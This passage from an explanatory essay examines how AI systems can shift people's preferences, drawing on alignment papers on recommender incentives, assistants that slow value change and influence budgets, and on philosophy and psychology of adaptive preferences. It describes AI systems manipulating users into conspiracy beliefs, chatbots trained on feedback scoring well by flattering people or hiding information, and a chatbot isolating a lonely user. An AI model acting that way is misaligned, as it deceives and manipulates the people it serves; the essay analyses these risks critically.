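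A shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait briefly interests users but makes them trust the recommendations less. A system that counts only the reward from the next step will keep serving it, while one that also counts later rewards may avoid it because lost trust lowers them. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

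The final-reward objective is even more open to manipulation. The system would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because Bob would judge that step after becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. People judge the answers after reading them, so a model can score well by flattering them or hiding information. The comparison is loose because it depends on several simplifications.

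If the objective uses only initial preferences, the system can't improve its score by changing the preferences that determine it. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him one, and if he returns to normal by chance, it will convert him again. The objective can also lead people away from their initial preferences. Derek, a character based on one of Parfit's examples, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant motivates him to become one, but he hates it, scoring it at −10 per step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial preferences still determine its score.

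Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid this kind of lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed without the system. This doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the assistant still turns him into one. Privileging one set of preferences doesn't help either if the chosen set belongs to the Derek who wants to write.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

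Carroll and colleagues also propose ParetoUD, which allows influence under strict conditions. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then picks a UD policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other UD policy is better under one reward function and at least as good under all the others.

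This rule would stop the slide in the stage example. Suppose we judge only the stage at which the person ends up, and count staying at stage 0 as doing nothing. Stage 1 passes because the person prefers it to stage 0 at every stage. Stage 2 also passes because the person is indifferent between it and stage 0 at the start, and prefers it at every later stage. Stage 3 fails because the person at the start rejects it. The rule doesn't choose between stages 1 and 2, since the person at the start prefers stage 1 but at every later stage prefers stage 2.

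The rule also doesn't need a common scale for earlier and later ratings, because it compares policies by only one set of preferences at a time. The calculation for Bob relied on the assumption that such a scale exists.

However, the rule is very cautious. The original Bob objects to all conspiracies, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The rule would also forbid the piano lessons. Every self the person could become has a veto, including selves that few people would want to become. Suppose an assistant could teach Bob to check his sources. He might welcome this now, but if the conspiracy theorist he could become would object, the rule forbids it. A society that applied the rule to its reforms would have had to keep slavery for as long as slaveholders objected to abolition.

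It also gives a special status to doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues need doing nothing as a baseline to define influence, which they take to be any departure from how the person's reward function would have developed without the system. They accept that this baseline can be hard to identify in practice. In year thirty of the invented country, doing nothing could mean switching the AI systems off or leaving them as they are, the two policies the citizens would be arguing about.

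Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change it. Even with this knowledge, the designer has to either accept a system that often does nothing or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

### Assistants that preserve earlier values

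A system that keeps serving outdated preferences could also hold back a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) models this possibility in a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant while social conditions change.

They represent values as positions in a space with many dimensions. V is the position of a user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the set of values that would serve the user best under present conditions. E can drift slowly, as when a population ages, or jump after a technological breakthrough. At each step, the user's values move towards E as she learns from experience, towards M because the assistant influences her, and towards the average values of the people she knows. They also move slightly at random. For a single user without the random part, the model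 is:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast the user learns from experience, λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and α is the strength of its influence. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this use of the term is unusual.

Suppose E moves at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at that speed too, with M trailing V by v/λ, because the assistant learns from the values the user has already had. The assistant therefore constantly pulls the user back. She falls behind E until the pull of experience is strong enough to make up for this, which happens at a distance of

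(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

If v is 0.002 per step and the other settings have the paper's default values (w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1), the user ends up 0.08 behind E, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. If α were 0.5, she would be 0.24 behind.

She would have trouble noticing this. In the model, users rely on an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate is v/λ = 0.02 however strong the influence is, and with the default settings, a gap that small means she uses the assistant about 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant could make it worse by hiding even that small gap.

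The paper proves that, under constant drift, the combined error of user and assistant rises with every increase in α, the strength of influence, so any fixed positive α adds error. In simulations of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, a population with α at 0.1 adapted quickly after an initial shock, while one with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept relying on its assistants. Assistants that updated their estimates faster did less harm.

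In another of their results, two communities live in circumstances that call for values of +1 and −1 respectively. If social influence is very strong compared with learning from experience, both communities end up with values near 0, which suit neither.

The delay gets worse if institutions respond to what people value. In this version of the model, E moves towards the population's average values, so slower change in users' values also slows change in their institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even when the assistants have no influence. With the default settings, it changes at a third of that speed, and with α at 0.5, at a seventh.

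As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants whose influence weakens when a user's values are far from E and returns once she has caught up. This had some success in their simulations, particularly when the assistant also updated its estimate faster during the change. But a real assistant would have to judge how far the user was from E, which would require a view about which values suit the times.

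All of these results follow from the model's assumptions, the most important of which is that people are worse off the further their values are from E. This amounts to assuming that society always moves in the direction people ought to follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the erosion of human rights as an example of a change for which the assumption would be wrong. They note that assistants anchored to earlier values might then protect people.

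In the invented country, E might be the set of values that makes living under AI government easiest. Assistants that preserved their users' values from year one would slow the fall from 80% to 5%. In the model, this would count as a failure to adapt, but the citizens of year one might have wanted assistants for that purpose. The model also assumes a fixed population, with no births or deaths. In a population with births and deaths, the protection would be temporary, because a citizen born in year twenty would have no values from year one for an assistant to preserve.

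## Adaptive preferences and approval of what cannot be undone

People's preferences can also change because an option has gone out of reach. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as the model for a class of human preferences. He was criticising the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, a law that kept the grapes from the fox would not make him worse off, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for the law.

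The citizens of the invented country may be like the fox. If they stopped wanting the power to overrule the AI systems because they no longer expected to use it, their contentment in year thirty is weak evidence that they are better off.

### The fox's change of mind

Elster calls a preference adaptive if a causal process has fitted it to the available options without the person intending or noticing this. He thinks the process relieves the discomfort of wanting something one cannot have. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, and he may be wrong about that. If he had instead stopped liking sweet things, he would not be mistaken, and learning that the grapes were sweet would not make him want them.

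Elster contrasts this process with deliberate character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist may want only desires that the world can satisfy, and work for years to acquire them. She ends up wanting what she can get, as the fox does, but she chose to change. Elster also thinks the hidden process tends to lower a person's opinion of what she can't have, while character planning tends to raise her opinion of what she can. Suppose two clerks fail to get a promotion. One decides that managers lead dreary lives. The other learns to enjoy the work she already does, and still thinks the promotion would have been good.

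Elster also separates adaptive preferences from those acquired by learning, and his test is whether the preference reverses when the option returns. Suppose a woman loses her driving licence, starts cycling and comes to prefer it. If she gets her licence back and at once prefers driving again, her preference for cycling was probably adaptive. If she keeps cycling, she may have discovered that she likes it. Elster's condition for autonomous wants is that a change in the available options alone should not reverse a person's strict preference for x over y, though it may make her indifferent between them.

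Nobody can run the test while the option is still missing, and a preference can persist after the option returns out of habit, without the person having learned anything. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* observes that logicians' theories of preference change do not give a clear account of adaptive preferences, although these seem to be an obvious example of such change. Part of the difficulty may be that the fox would walk away from the grapes whether he had changed his beliefs, his tastes or only what he pays attention to.

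Elster applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers were content with little before it, and townspeople were frustrated afterwards because their wants grew faster than their incomes. Someone who counted only satisfied wants would have to prefer village life. Elster thought this conclusion was unsafe if the villagers were content only because they had no alternative.

### Contentment among deprived people

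The economist Amartya Sen used a similar idea to explain why poor people's satisfaction can mislead those who want to help them. Landless labourers, or wives under their husbands' control, may train themselves to want only what they can realistically hope for, because constantly grieving over a situation they can't change would be hard to bear. Sen cites a survey by health officials near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that governments should consider what people can do and be, such as whether they can read and live long lives, as well as how satisfied they are.

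The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives another Indian example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet they seem to have felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he despised them, these women had never known anything better, so they had no earlier preference to return to. The same is true of a citizen born in year five of the invented country.

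Nussbaum also points out that adapting is often healthy. A child who wants to be the greatest opera singer in the world usually grows out of it, and few people would call the adult's more modest wishes defective. Nussbaum distinguishes this adult from the women in Andhra Pradesh using a list of ten central capabilities that everyone is entitled to, including bodily health, education of the mind and control over one's political environment. In her view, contentment without clean water is suspect however it came about, because people need clean water.

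Isaiah Berlin found the same problem in his own definition of freedom. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described a person as unfree to the extent that others prevent her from doing what she wants. He later saw that this would let a tyrant free people by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he corrected the definition so that a person's freedom depends on which options are open to her, whether or not she wants to take them, which means that a prisoner who has come to love his cell is still unfree.

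### When adapting is reasonable

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences people have adapted to their options are fully rational and worth pursuing. Most people choose a career and a partner from the few available to them, then come to care about the ones they chose more than any others. Suppose a violinist loses two fingers and takes up composing, which she grows to love. It would be strange to tell her that her love of composing doesn't count because she would never have started if she could still play.

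Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person herself appraises them. A composer can know exactly why she began composing and still endorse her preference. A clerk who despises managers might disown that attitude if he realised he had acquired it the day they turned him down. But the appraisal may have adapted too. A woman who has learned to accept her husband's authority may also approve of having learned it. Bruckner can answer that anyone judging a preference must use some set of values, and that it is unclear why an outsider's should replace hers.

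Elizabeth Barnes raises a different objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and some philosophers dismiss these reports as adaptive preferences. Barnes replies that this is circular, because a philosopher who calls someone's contentment adaptive in the critical sense must already believe that her condition is bad for her, and her testimony was supposed to be evidence on that question. In a society that regarded being gay as a misfortune, the same reasoning would justify dismissing the testimony of contented gay people. Non-disabled people have also adapted to the only bodies they know, but philosophers seldom discount their contentment.

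Barnes doesn't deny that oppression can distort what people want. A critic who wants to discount someone's approval can answer her objection with evidence that doesn't depend on that approval, as Sen did by pointing to the widows' living conditions. Such evidence is easier to find for malnutrition than for deafness, and it may be harder still to find for a form of government that feeds and educates everyone.

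In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a person's preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. Khader doesn't think people with such preferences lack autonomy. A woman who eats last and least in a poor household may believe she deserves less. Or she may be hungry and resentful, and eat less because she would be destitute if her in-laws threw her out. Aid workers who assume she undervalues herself might give her lessons in self-esteem when she needs an income, so Khader wants them to deliberate with her about what she needs.

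This account requires some idea of what flourishing is. Khader proposes a deliberately vague and minimal one that people from different cultures could work out together. They would probably agree about food and safety but might disagree about self-government. Citizens of year one would certainly disagree with citizens of year thirty about self-government.

### The verdicts on the thirty-year case

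| Account | What it asks about the citizens of year thirty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Would they want the power to overrule the systems again if it became a real prospect? | Their approval is suspect if they would |
| Sen and Nussbaum | Have they lost a capability that everyone should have? | Contentment doesn't excuse the loss, but they may still have the capability if the referendum would work |
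| Berlin | Which doors are open to them? | Losing the desire has not made them freer, and an effective referendum clause keeps one door open |
| Bruckner | Do they endorse their preference when they consider how they came by it? | Their approval is sound if they do |
| Barnes | Is there independent evidence that AI government is bad for them? | Their testimony counts unless a critic can supply some |
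| Khader | Does their preference conflict with basic flourishing, and did bad conditions produce it? | Probably not suspect if they are healthy, educated and safe, unless self-government is part of basic flourishing |

Elster's account is the hardest to apply, because the referendum clause meant that the citizens as a group could always choose human government. But a single citizen could have it only if most other voters also wanted it. When 80% wanted the power to take decisions back, she could want it too and expect to keep it. Once support fell to 30%, she was unlikely to get what she wanted, and it would have been more comfortable to decide that it wasn't worth having. If she did, support fell a little further, and the option became more remote for everyone who still wanted it. Each citizen could therefore be in the fox's position even though the electorate as a whole was not.

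A strong campaign for restoration could serve as Elster's test. If a new party came close to winning a referendum, and millions of people who had shown no interest in self-government then said they had always valued it, their earlier indifference would look adaptive. But the party might have persuaded them with good arguments, so investigators would need to know whether support rose for that reason or because victory had become possible.

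Nussbaum's verdict depends on a distinction between being able to do something and doing it. Someone who fasts for religious reasons has the capability to eat well, unlike someone who is starving. Citizens who could vote to overrule the AI systems but never want to are like the person who fasts. They would be more like the starving person if they had lost the knowledge of public affairs needed to use the vote.

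### Liking a choice that is final

The philosophers disagree about when adaptation discredits approval, but most assume that people do adapt to what they can't change. Psychologists have tested that assumption. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, drew partly on Elster for the hypothesis that people come to see an event as more desirable when it seems more likely and less desirable when it seems less likely.

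The best-known experiments on final choices are by Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*. They taught 64 Harvard students to print photographs. Each student printed two personally meaningful pictures, kept one and gave the other away. Gilbert and Ebert told a randomly chosen group that they could swap the prints within the next few days, and told the rest that the choice was final. In each group, some students then predicted how much they would like their print a few days later. The others took their prints home and reported how much they actually liked them.

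Students who predicted their feelings did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference. Among the students who went home, those who could not swap grew fonder of their print, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could. The effect size was r = .45, where 0 means no effect and psychologists usually call .3 medium and .5 large. Gilbert and Ebert sent out another questionnaire about nine days after the choice, when nobody could swap any longer. The effect was still r = .39, but now only marginally significant (p = .06).

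The second experiment ruled out the possibility that students chose more carefully because they knew their choice was final. Another 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between copies of the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only afterward whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before (r = .54), while the ranking barely changed among those who could (r = .08). The difference between the groups had an effect size of r = .37. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two conditions to 89 other students, 66.3% said they would rather be in the one that allowed an exchange.

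These samples were small, and the main result about photographs came from only 25 students, after Gilbert and Ebert had excluded several others, including the one student who swapped. A rough 95% confidence interval around the r of .45 runs from about .06 to .72, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The exclusion also matters when judging the whole value of an option, because it removed the only student who had used the option to swap.

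Other researchers have found similar results. Frey, Kumpf and colleagues (1984), in *Re-evaluation of decision alternatives dependent upon the reversibility of a decision*, had already reported that people's re-evaluation of two alternatives increased with time after an irreversible choice and decreased after a reversible one. *Reversible decisions* (2013) describes three studies of what people think about after choosing. After an irreversible choice, they more easily thought of the chosen option's good points and the rejected option's bad points. After a reversible choice, the chosen option's bad points and the rejected option's good points tended to come to mind more easily. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016), concludes that earlier research had unequivocally shown lower satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions.

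"Unequivocally" seems too strong. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, questioned whether the effect holds for every decision, and in two studies they linked the loss of satisfaction to choices based on quality rather than taste. There also appears to be no direct replication of the photography or poster experiment. In a related method, induced compliance, people argue for a view they don't hold, and researchers check whether their attitudes move towards it. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, defend a replication that found no such shift, and they report that small samples are common in research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with one's actions. That replication didn't test reversible choices, but it is a reason to wait for larger studies before relying on the size of Gilbert and Ebert's effect.

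These experiments were also short. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes work by the psychologist Shiner, who suggested in 2015 that researchers should examine whether feelings about a decision last. How people feel about a poster after fifteen minutes is weak evidence of how they would feel about a form of government after thirty years.

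### Attitudes when a policy takes effect

The psychologist Kristin Laurin studied something closer to politics. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after an expected change became real. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes:

- In San Francisco, 29 residents answered a survey the day before a ban on selling plastic water bottles, and 50 others answered in the following week. Those who answered later were more favourable.
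- In Ontario, Laurin surveyed smokers about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, 127 of them two days before it began and 121 two days after. Those who answered afterwards remembered having smoked less in those places than they had said in an earlier survey.
- In the United States, 621 people rated Donald Trump in early December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January and in the three days after it. Afterwards, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative.

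The American study is the strongest of the three because Laurin followed the same people and registered her plan of analysis in advance. Her ratio compares how many people became more positive with how many became more negative, so it doesn't measure how far their ratings moved. If 60% changed their rating, for example, about 40% became more positive and 20% more negative, but each might have moved by a single point. The study also had no comparison group for whom the inauguration didn't happen, so coverage of the ceremony may have contributed to the change.

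People could also have become more positive because the new situation was better than they had feared. Laurin checked for this and found the shift whether or not participants said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of Trump, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. Even people who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration showed it. This supports the view that they were adjusting to the fact that he was president, though people don't always know what has influenced them. No independent replication of the three studies seems to have been published.

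According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin infers that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate later opposition to it. A government that wanted to transfer decisions to AI systems could take this as encouragement to do so before the public approved, expecting approval to follow.

People do not always come to approve of an outcome as it becomes more certain. PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith in the 2020* (2022) reports that Republicans became less likely to regard the 2020 presidential election as legitimate as it grew clearer that Joe Biden had won. They may have reduced their discomfort by rejecting the result instead of learning to like it. Two earlier experiments suggest when each reaction is likely. Laurin et al. told some participants that a restriction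 on their freedom was certain to take effect, and others that there was a small chance it would not. The first group viewed the restriction more favourably than a control group did and valued the lost freedom less. The second group did the reverse. In late 2020, many Republicans may have thought the result could still change, which would make their situation similar to the second group's.

If this is right, the referendum clause may sustain the resentment of the invented country's citizens and make them value self-government more, as long as they think a vote to restore human government might succeed. Once they see no chance of that, they may begin to approve of AI government, even though the wording of the constitution hasn't changed.

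### Living with a colostomy

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes from the bowel into a bag. Surgeons can later reverse some colostomies, so some people have lived with one and then returned to normal. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and co-authors surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public online.

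Researchers measured how bad people thought a colostomy was with a time trade-off, which asks how much life someone would give up to avoid a condition. A person who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight and a half years without one gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.85. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did, although both groups knew from experience what it was like.

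Current patients may overrate life with a colostomy because they have to live with one. Former patients may underrate it because they have forgotten how well they coped, or because they now have reason to be pleased with their recovery. The disagreement alone doesn't show which group is mistaken. Some disagreements about health come from the questionnaire. *It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2006) points out that respondents have to decide for themselves what the points on a rating scale mean. A time trade-off should suffer less from this problem, because a year is the same length for everyone.

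It is also possible that neither group is mistaken. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients for six months after surgery. Of these, 41 had a colostomy or similar opening that could be reversed, and 30 had a permanent one. The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

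| Group and measure | One week after leaving hospital | Six months | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, life satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.52 | .32 |
| Reversible, life satisfaction | 4.44 | 3.95 | .28 |
| Permanent, ladder | 5.57 | 6.89 | .62 |
| Reversible, ladder | 5.80 | 5.29 | .22 |

The effect size d expresses the change in standard deviations, and .2 is usually considered small and .5 medium. The improvement in the permanent group was statistically significant on both measures, but the decline in the reversible group was not. After six months, the patients with reversible colostomies were less satisfied on average, although they had better prospects and the two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms. If the reversible group never adapted because they were waiting for their second operation, they may later have reported truthfully, as former patients, that life with a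 colostomy was bad for them, while patients with permanent colostomies could report just as truthfully that it was better than that.

Smith and colleagues could not assign patients at random, but whether a colostomy is reversible depends mostly on anatomy. They also controlled for sex, symptoms and the illness that had led to surgery. The more serious weakness is that only 33 patients gave ratings both at the start and at six months, partly because 13 in the reversible group had already had their second operation. An analysis of those 33 alone found similar results.

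### Discounting approval and discounting regret

Together these studies make it plausible that believing an outcome is permanent makes people like it more. Even so, their approval could still be useful evidence of how good the outcome is. In *Happily Hopeless*, the permanent group rose by 1.32 points on the ladder and the reversible group fell by 0.51, a difference of about 1.8 points. If permanence always added 1.8 points, we could subtract that amount, and good outcomes would still score higher than bad ones.

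The problem is worse if permanence raises people's ratings more when the outcome is worse. Suppose people would rate a good form of government 7 and a bad one 3 if they thought they could leave either, and that believing the arrangement is permanent closes three quarters of the distance between each rating and 8. The good government then gets 7.75 and the bad one 6.75, so a difference of 4 points shrinks to 1, which is easy to miss in a survey. L. A. Paul's example of the enthusiastic vampires raises the same difficulty, but there the bite changes their values. Here, knowing that they can't go back is enough to change people. None of the three sets of studies measured whether the effect is larger for worse outcomes, so nobody knows how much to discount the approval of the citizens of year thirty.

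The case for the earlier standpoint also weakens. The citizens of year one had only ever lived under human government and had no alternative to it, so their attachment to it may be adaptive as well. Their fears about AI government were probably exaggerated. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) explains that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event, especially a bad one, will affect them, because they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of it. The 5% who still want their power back in year thirty may value it partly because they think there is a small chance of getting it, as the participants in Laurin et al. did.

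These biases don't cancel out. A citizen who overestimated how miserable she would be under AI government was wrong about her future feelings, but she may still have been right that people ought to govern themselves. A citizen in year thirty may like AI government partly because it is permanent and still be right that it treats sick people better. Evidence about how people adapt bears most directly on claims about satisfaction, and less on other reasons for preferring one form of government.

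Someone could still use the studies to argue that the invented country should abolish its referendum clause. Almost nobody wants to use the clause, and it makes people less content if they are happier with what they can't change. But Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about an option beforehand and could make a dreadful mistake. Smith and colleagues also doubt that doctors should recommend a permanent colostomy to a patient who could have a temporary one, even though she might be more satisfied with the permanent one. Berlin's objection also applies, because a government that removes an option so that people will stop wanting it makes them less free, even though they are more content.

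The country could at least measure the effect. It could introduce the same AI system in forty towns, tell a random half that the arrangement is permanent, and tell the rest that they will vote on it in five years. If 88% approved in the first group and 70% in the second, the 18-point difference would come from what they were told, since the towns are otherwise alike. But the experiment couldn't show which figure is closer to what the system deserves, because the prospect of a vote may have led people in the second group to look for faults, and they may have found real ones.

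## Tests of whether a change of values was legitimate

Nobody knows how much to discount approval that comes from believing an outcome is permanent, so another approach is to look at how people came to approve. A change of values is legitimate if the process that produced it leaves the later endorsement its authority. The contentment of the invented country's citizens in year thirty should carry weight if they lost interest in self-government through such a process, but much less if a ministry conditioned them. Frankfurt thought it made no difference how a person came to want what she wants, so anyone who proposes a test of legitimacy has to explain which histories matter and why.

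### Christman's test

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman accepts that no person is self-made, because outside influences shape everyone's values. He wants to know which influences leave a person's desires her own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his test. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
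- her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Suppose in year eight a ministry secretly paid television writers to make elected officials look ridiculous. One citizen lost interest in elections because of these programmes, and would have switched them off in disgust if she had known about the payments. Even if she is content now, she fails the first condition. Her neighbour lost interest after working in a hospital where the AI systems halved the waiting list. He knew what was changing his mind and didn't object, so he probably passes.

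The test doesn't restrict what people may end up wanting or how they come to want it. Christman says that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to remove her craving is an everyday example.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes two weaknesses in the test. Whether someone would have resisted can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as how tired she was that day. And someone who loves being able to play the piano might well have resisted her lessons because she hated how her teacher taught, but it would be odd to say that her love of the piano isn't her own. Christman later revised the test to depend on whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on how she acquired it (Weimer 2009, *Beyond History*). The pianist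 passes the revised test. But the test relies on a person's present self to judge her past, and that self may be the product of manipulation.

### Values implanted overnight

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates this problem with cases of "psychological twins", two people who have exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. If only present self-approval matters, both twins have equal authority over their own lives. Most people feel that they don't, and the twins differ only in their histories.

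Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes an exceptionally kind person who worked hard to become kind. Overnight and without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Frankfurt would hold her responsible as long as she is wholeheartedly behind her new desires and they fit together well. Mele thinks she isn't responsible. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a 2020 commentary on Mele's work, argues that the reversal may reduce her blame, but that we should explain away the intuition that it removes all blame.

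The case bears on how much weight someone's approval should carry, which is a separate question from blame. If the killer is not blameworthy because her values are too foreign to her, her satisfaction with those values is also poor evidence that the manipulators did her no wrong.

Mele's diagnosis is that the new values bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles, and that she is now unable to shed them. He allows exceptions if she arranged the bypassing herself, as a smoker does by hiring a hypnotist, or if she already had attitudes that would support the new value.

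This is harder to apply to the invented country. In Mele's clearest cases, the manipulation is sudden and reverses values the person was responsible for having. A ministry that worked on its citizens for twenty years would have given them many chances to notice and push back, but a slow change is harder to notice than a sudden one.

### Daniel and Elsa

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. The value change problem is to ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

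*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his jazz-loving friend hears something valuable that he can't yet hear. He listens attentively for several weeks and eventually loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so whether loving jazz is good or bad can't explain the difference in legitimacy between the two changes.

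Ammann judges legitimacy by how far the person determined the process herself, including whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped listening at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them one jazz video after another. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because Finley could have closed the app, but they never set out to explore jazz, and the company designed the system to make money.

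Her essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* explains how a system could cause such changes without anyone intending it. A system that predicts what people want can improve its accuracy by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. For example, an assistant might narrow a user's tastes until she always orders a burger and fries. In a comment on the essay, a researcher objects that systems don't necessarily gain from making people predictable, since clickbait can get a click now but make the user less predictable later. He adds that the problem would remain even if every company were benevolent, because designers don't know how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann largely agrees with him.

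The opposite risk is that a system holds people to the values they have already stated. Ammann draws on the philosopher Nguyen, who observes that a metric directs attention towards what it measures. Students and teachers who concentrate on grades may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. A hiring system that strictly applies a company's present criteria will reject the unusual applicant who might have taught the company to look for something else. A country that protected its citizens from every influence on their values would also make the mistake of holding them to the values they already had.

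### Manipulation and an influence budget

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They don't fully define either of the last two, but they collect several proposals. The philosopher Ben Colburn proposes that covert influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand correctly why they have their preferences. This rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate character planning. Sunstein suggests that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

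The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act would prohibit subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause them physical or psychological harm. If such techniques made a citizen content, she might struggle to show that they had harmed her.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the amount of influence as well as its kind. Under their "bounded influence" constraint, a designer compares a person's expected preferences under an AI system with those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. Let D(t) be the distance between the two at time t. The system must satisfy two conditions:

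D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

D(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap at each step.

Suppose we measure preferences once a month, B is 24 and δ is 4. An assistant that moves a user 1 point from the baseline and leaves her there uses up the budget in 24 months. One that moves her 4 points for six months and then lets her return to the baseline also uses it all. The budget therefore penalises changes that last, which is useful to someone worried about irreversibility, but it also penalises lasting improvements.

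Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, so the assistant could move her the full 4 points in a single month. Using expected preferences causes another problem. If a system had an equal chance of moving a user 5 points to the political left or right, her expected position would not change and D would be zero, although the system was certain to change her. A designer could fix this by measuring the size of each possible change before averaging.

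The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. An assistant that helped an addict recover would move him far from where he was heading, and a strict budget would count this against the assistant.

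### Five cases

**Education.** Schools change children's values for years, mostly without their consent. Christman's test gives odd results for a six-year-old, who may resist learning to share and happily absorb a prejudice. Ammann says her own account still needs testing against parenting and education. A more useful question is how schooling affects the child's later ability to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that, on some views, autonomy is the core goal of liberal education. By that standard, a school that teaches pupils both to respect elections and to argue against them does better than one that teaches only respect.

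**Falling in love.** Few people decide to fall in love, and many couldn't stop by trying. But a person in the early stages can usually decline another dinner, ask her friends what they think, or move away, so most love can meet Ammann's criterion unless it is read as requiring a deliberate start. Mele's exceptions also support calling love legitimate, since most people who fall in love already valued companionship. The change would not be legitimate if a company designed a chatbot to isolate a lonely user from her friends until she loved it. Her feelings might be just as strong, but the company would have weakened her ability to step back.

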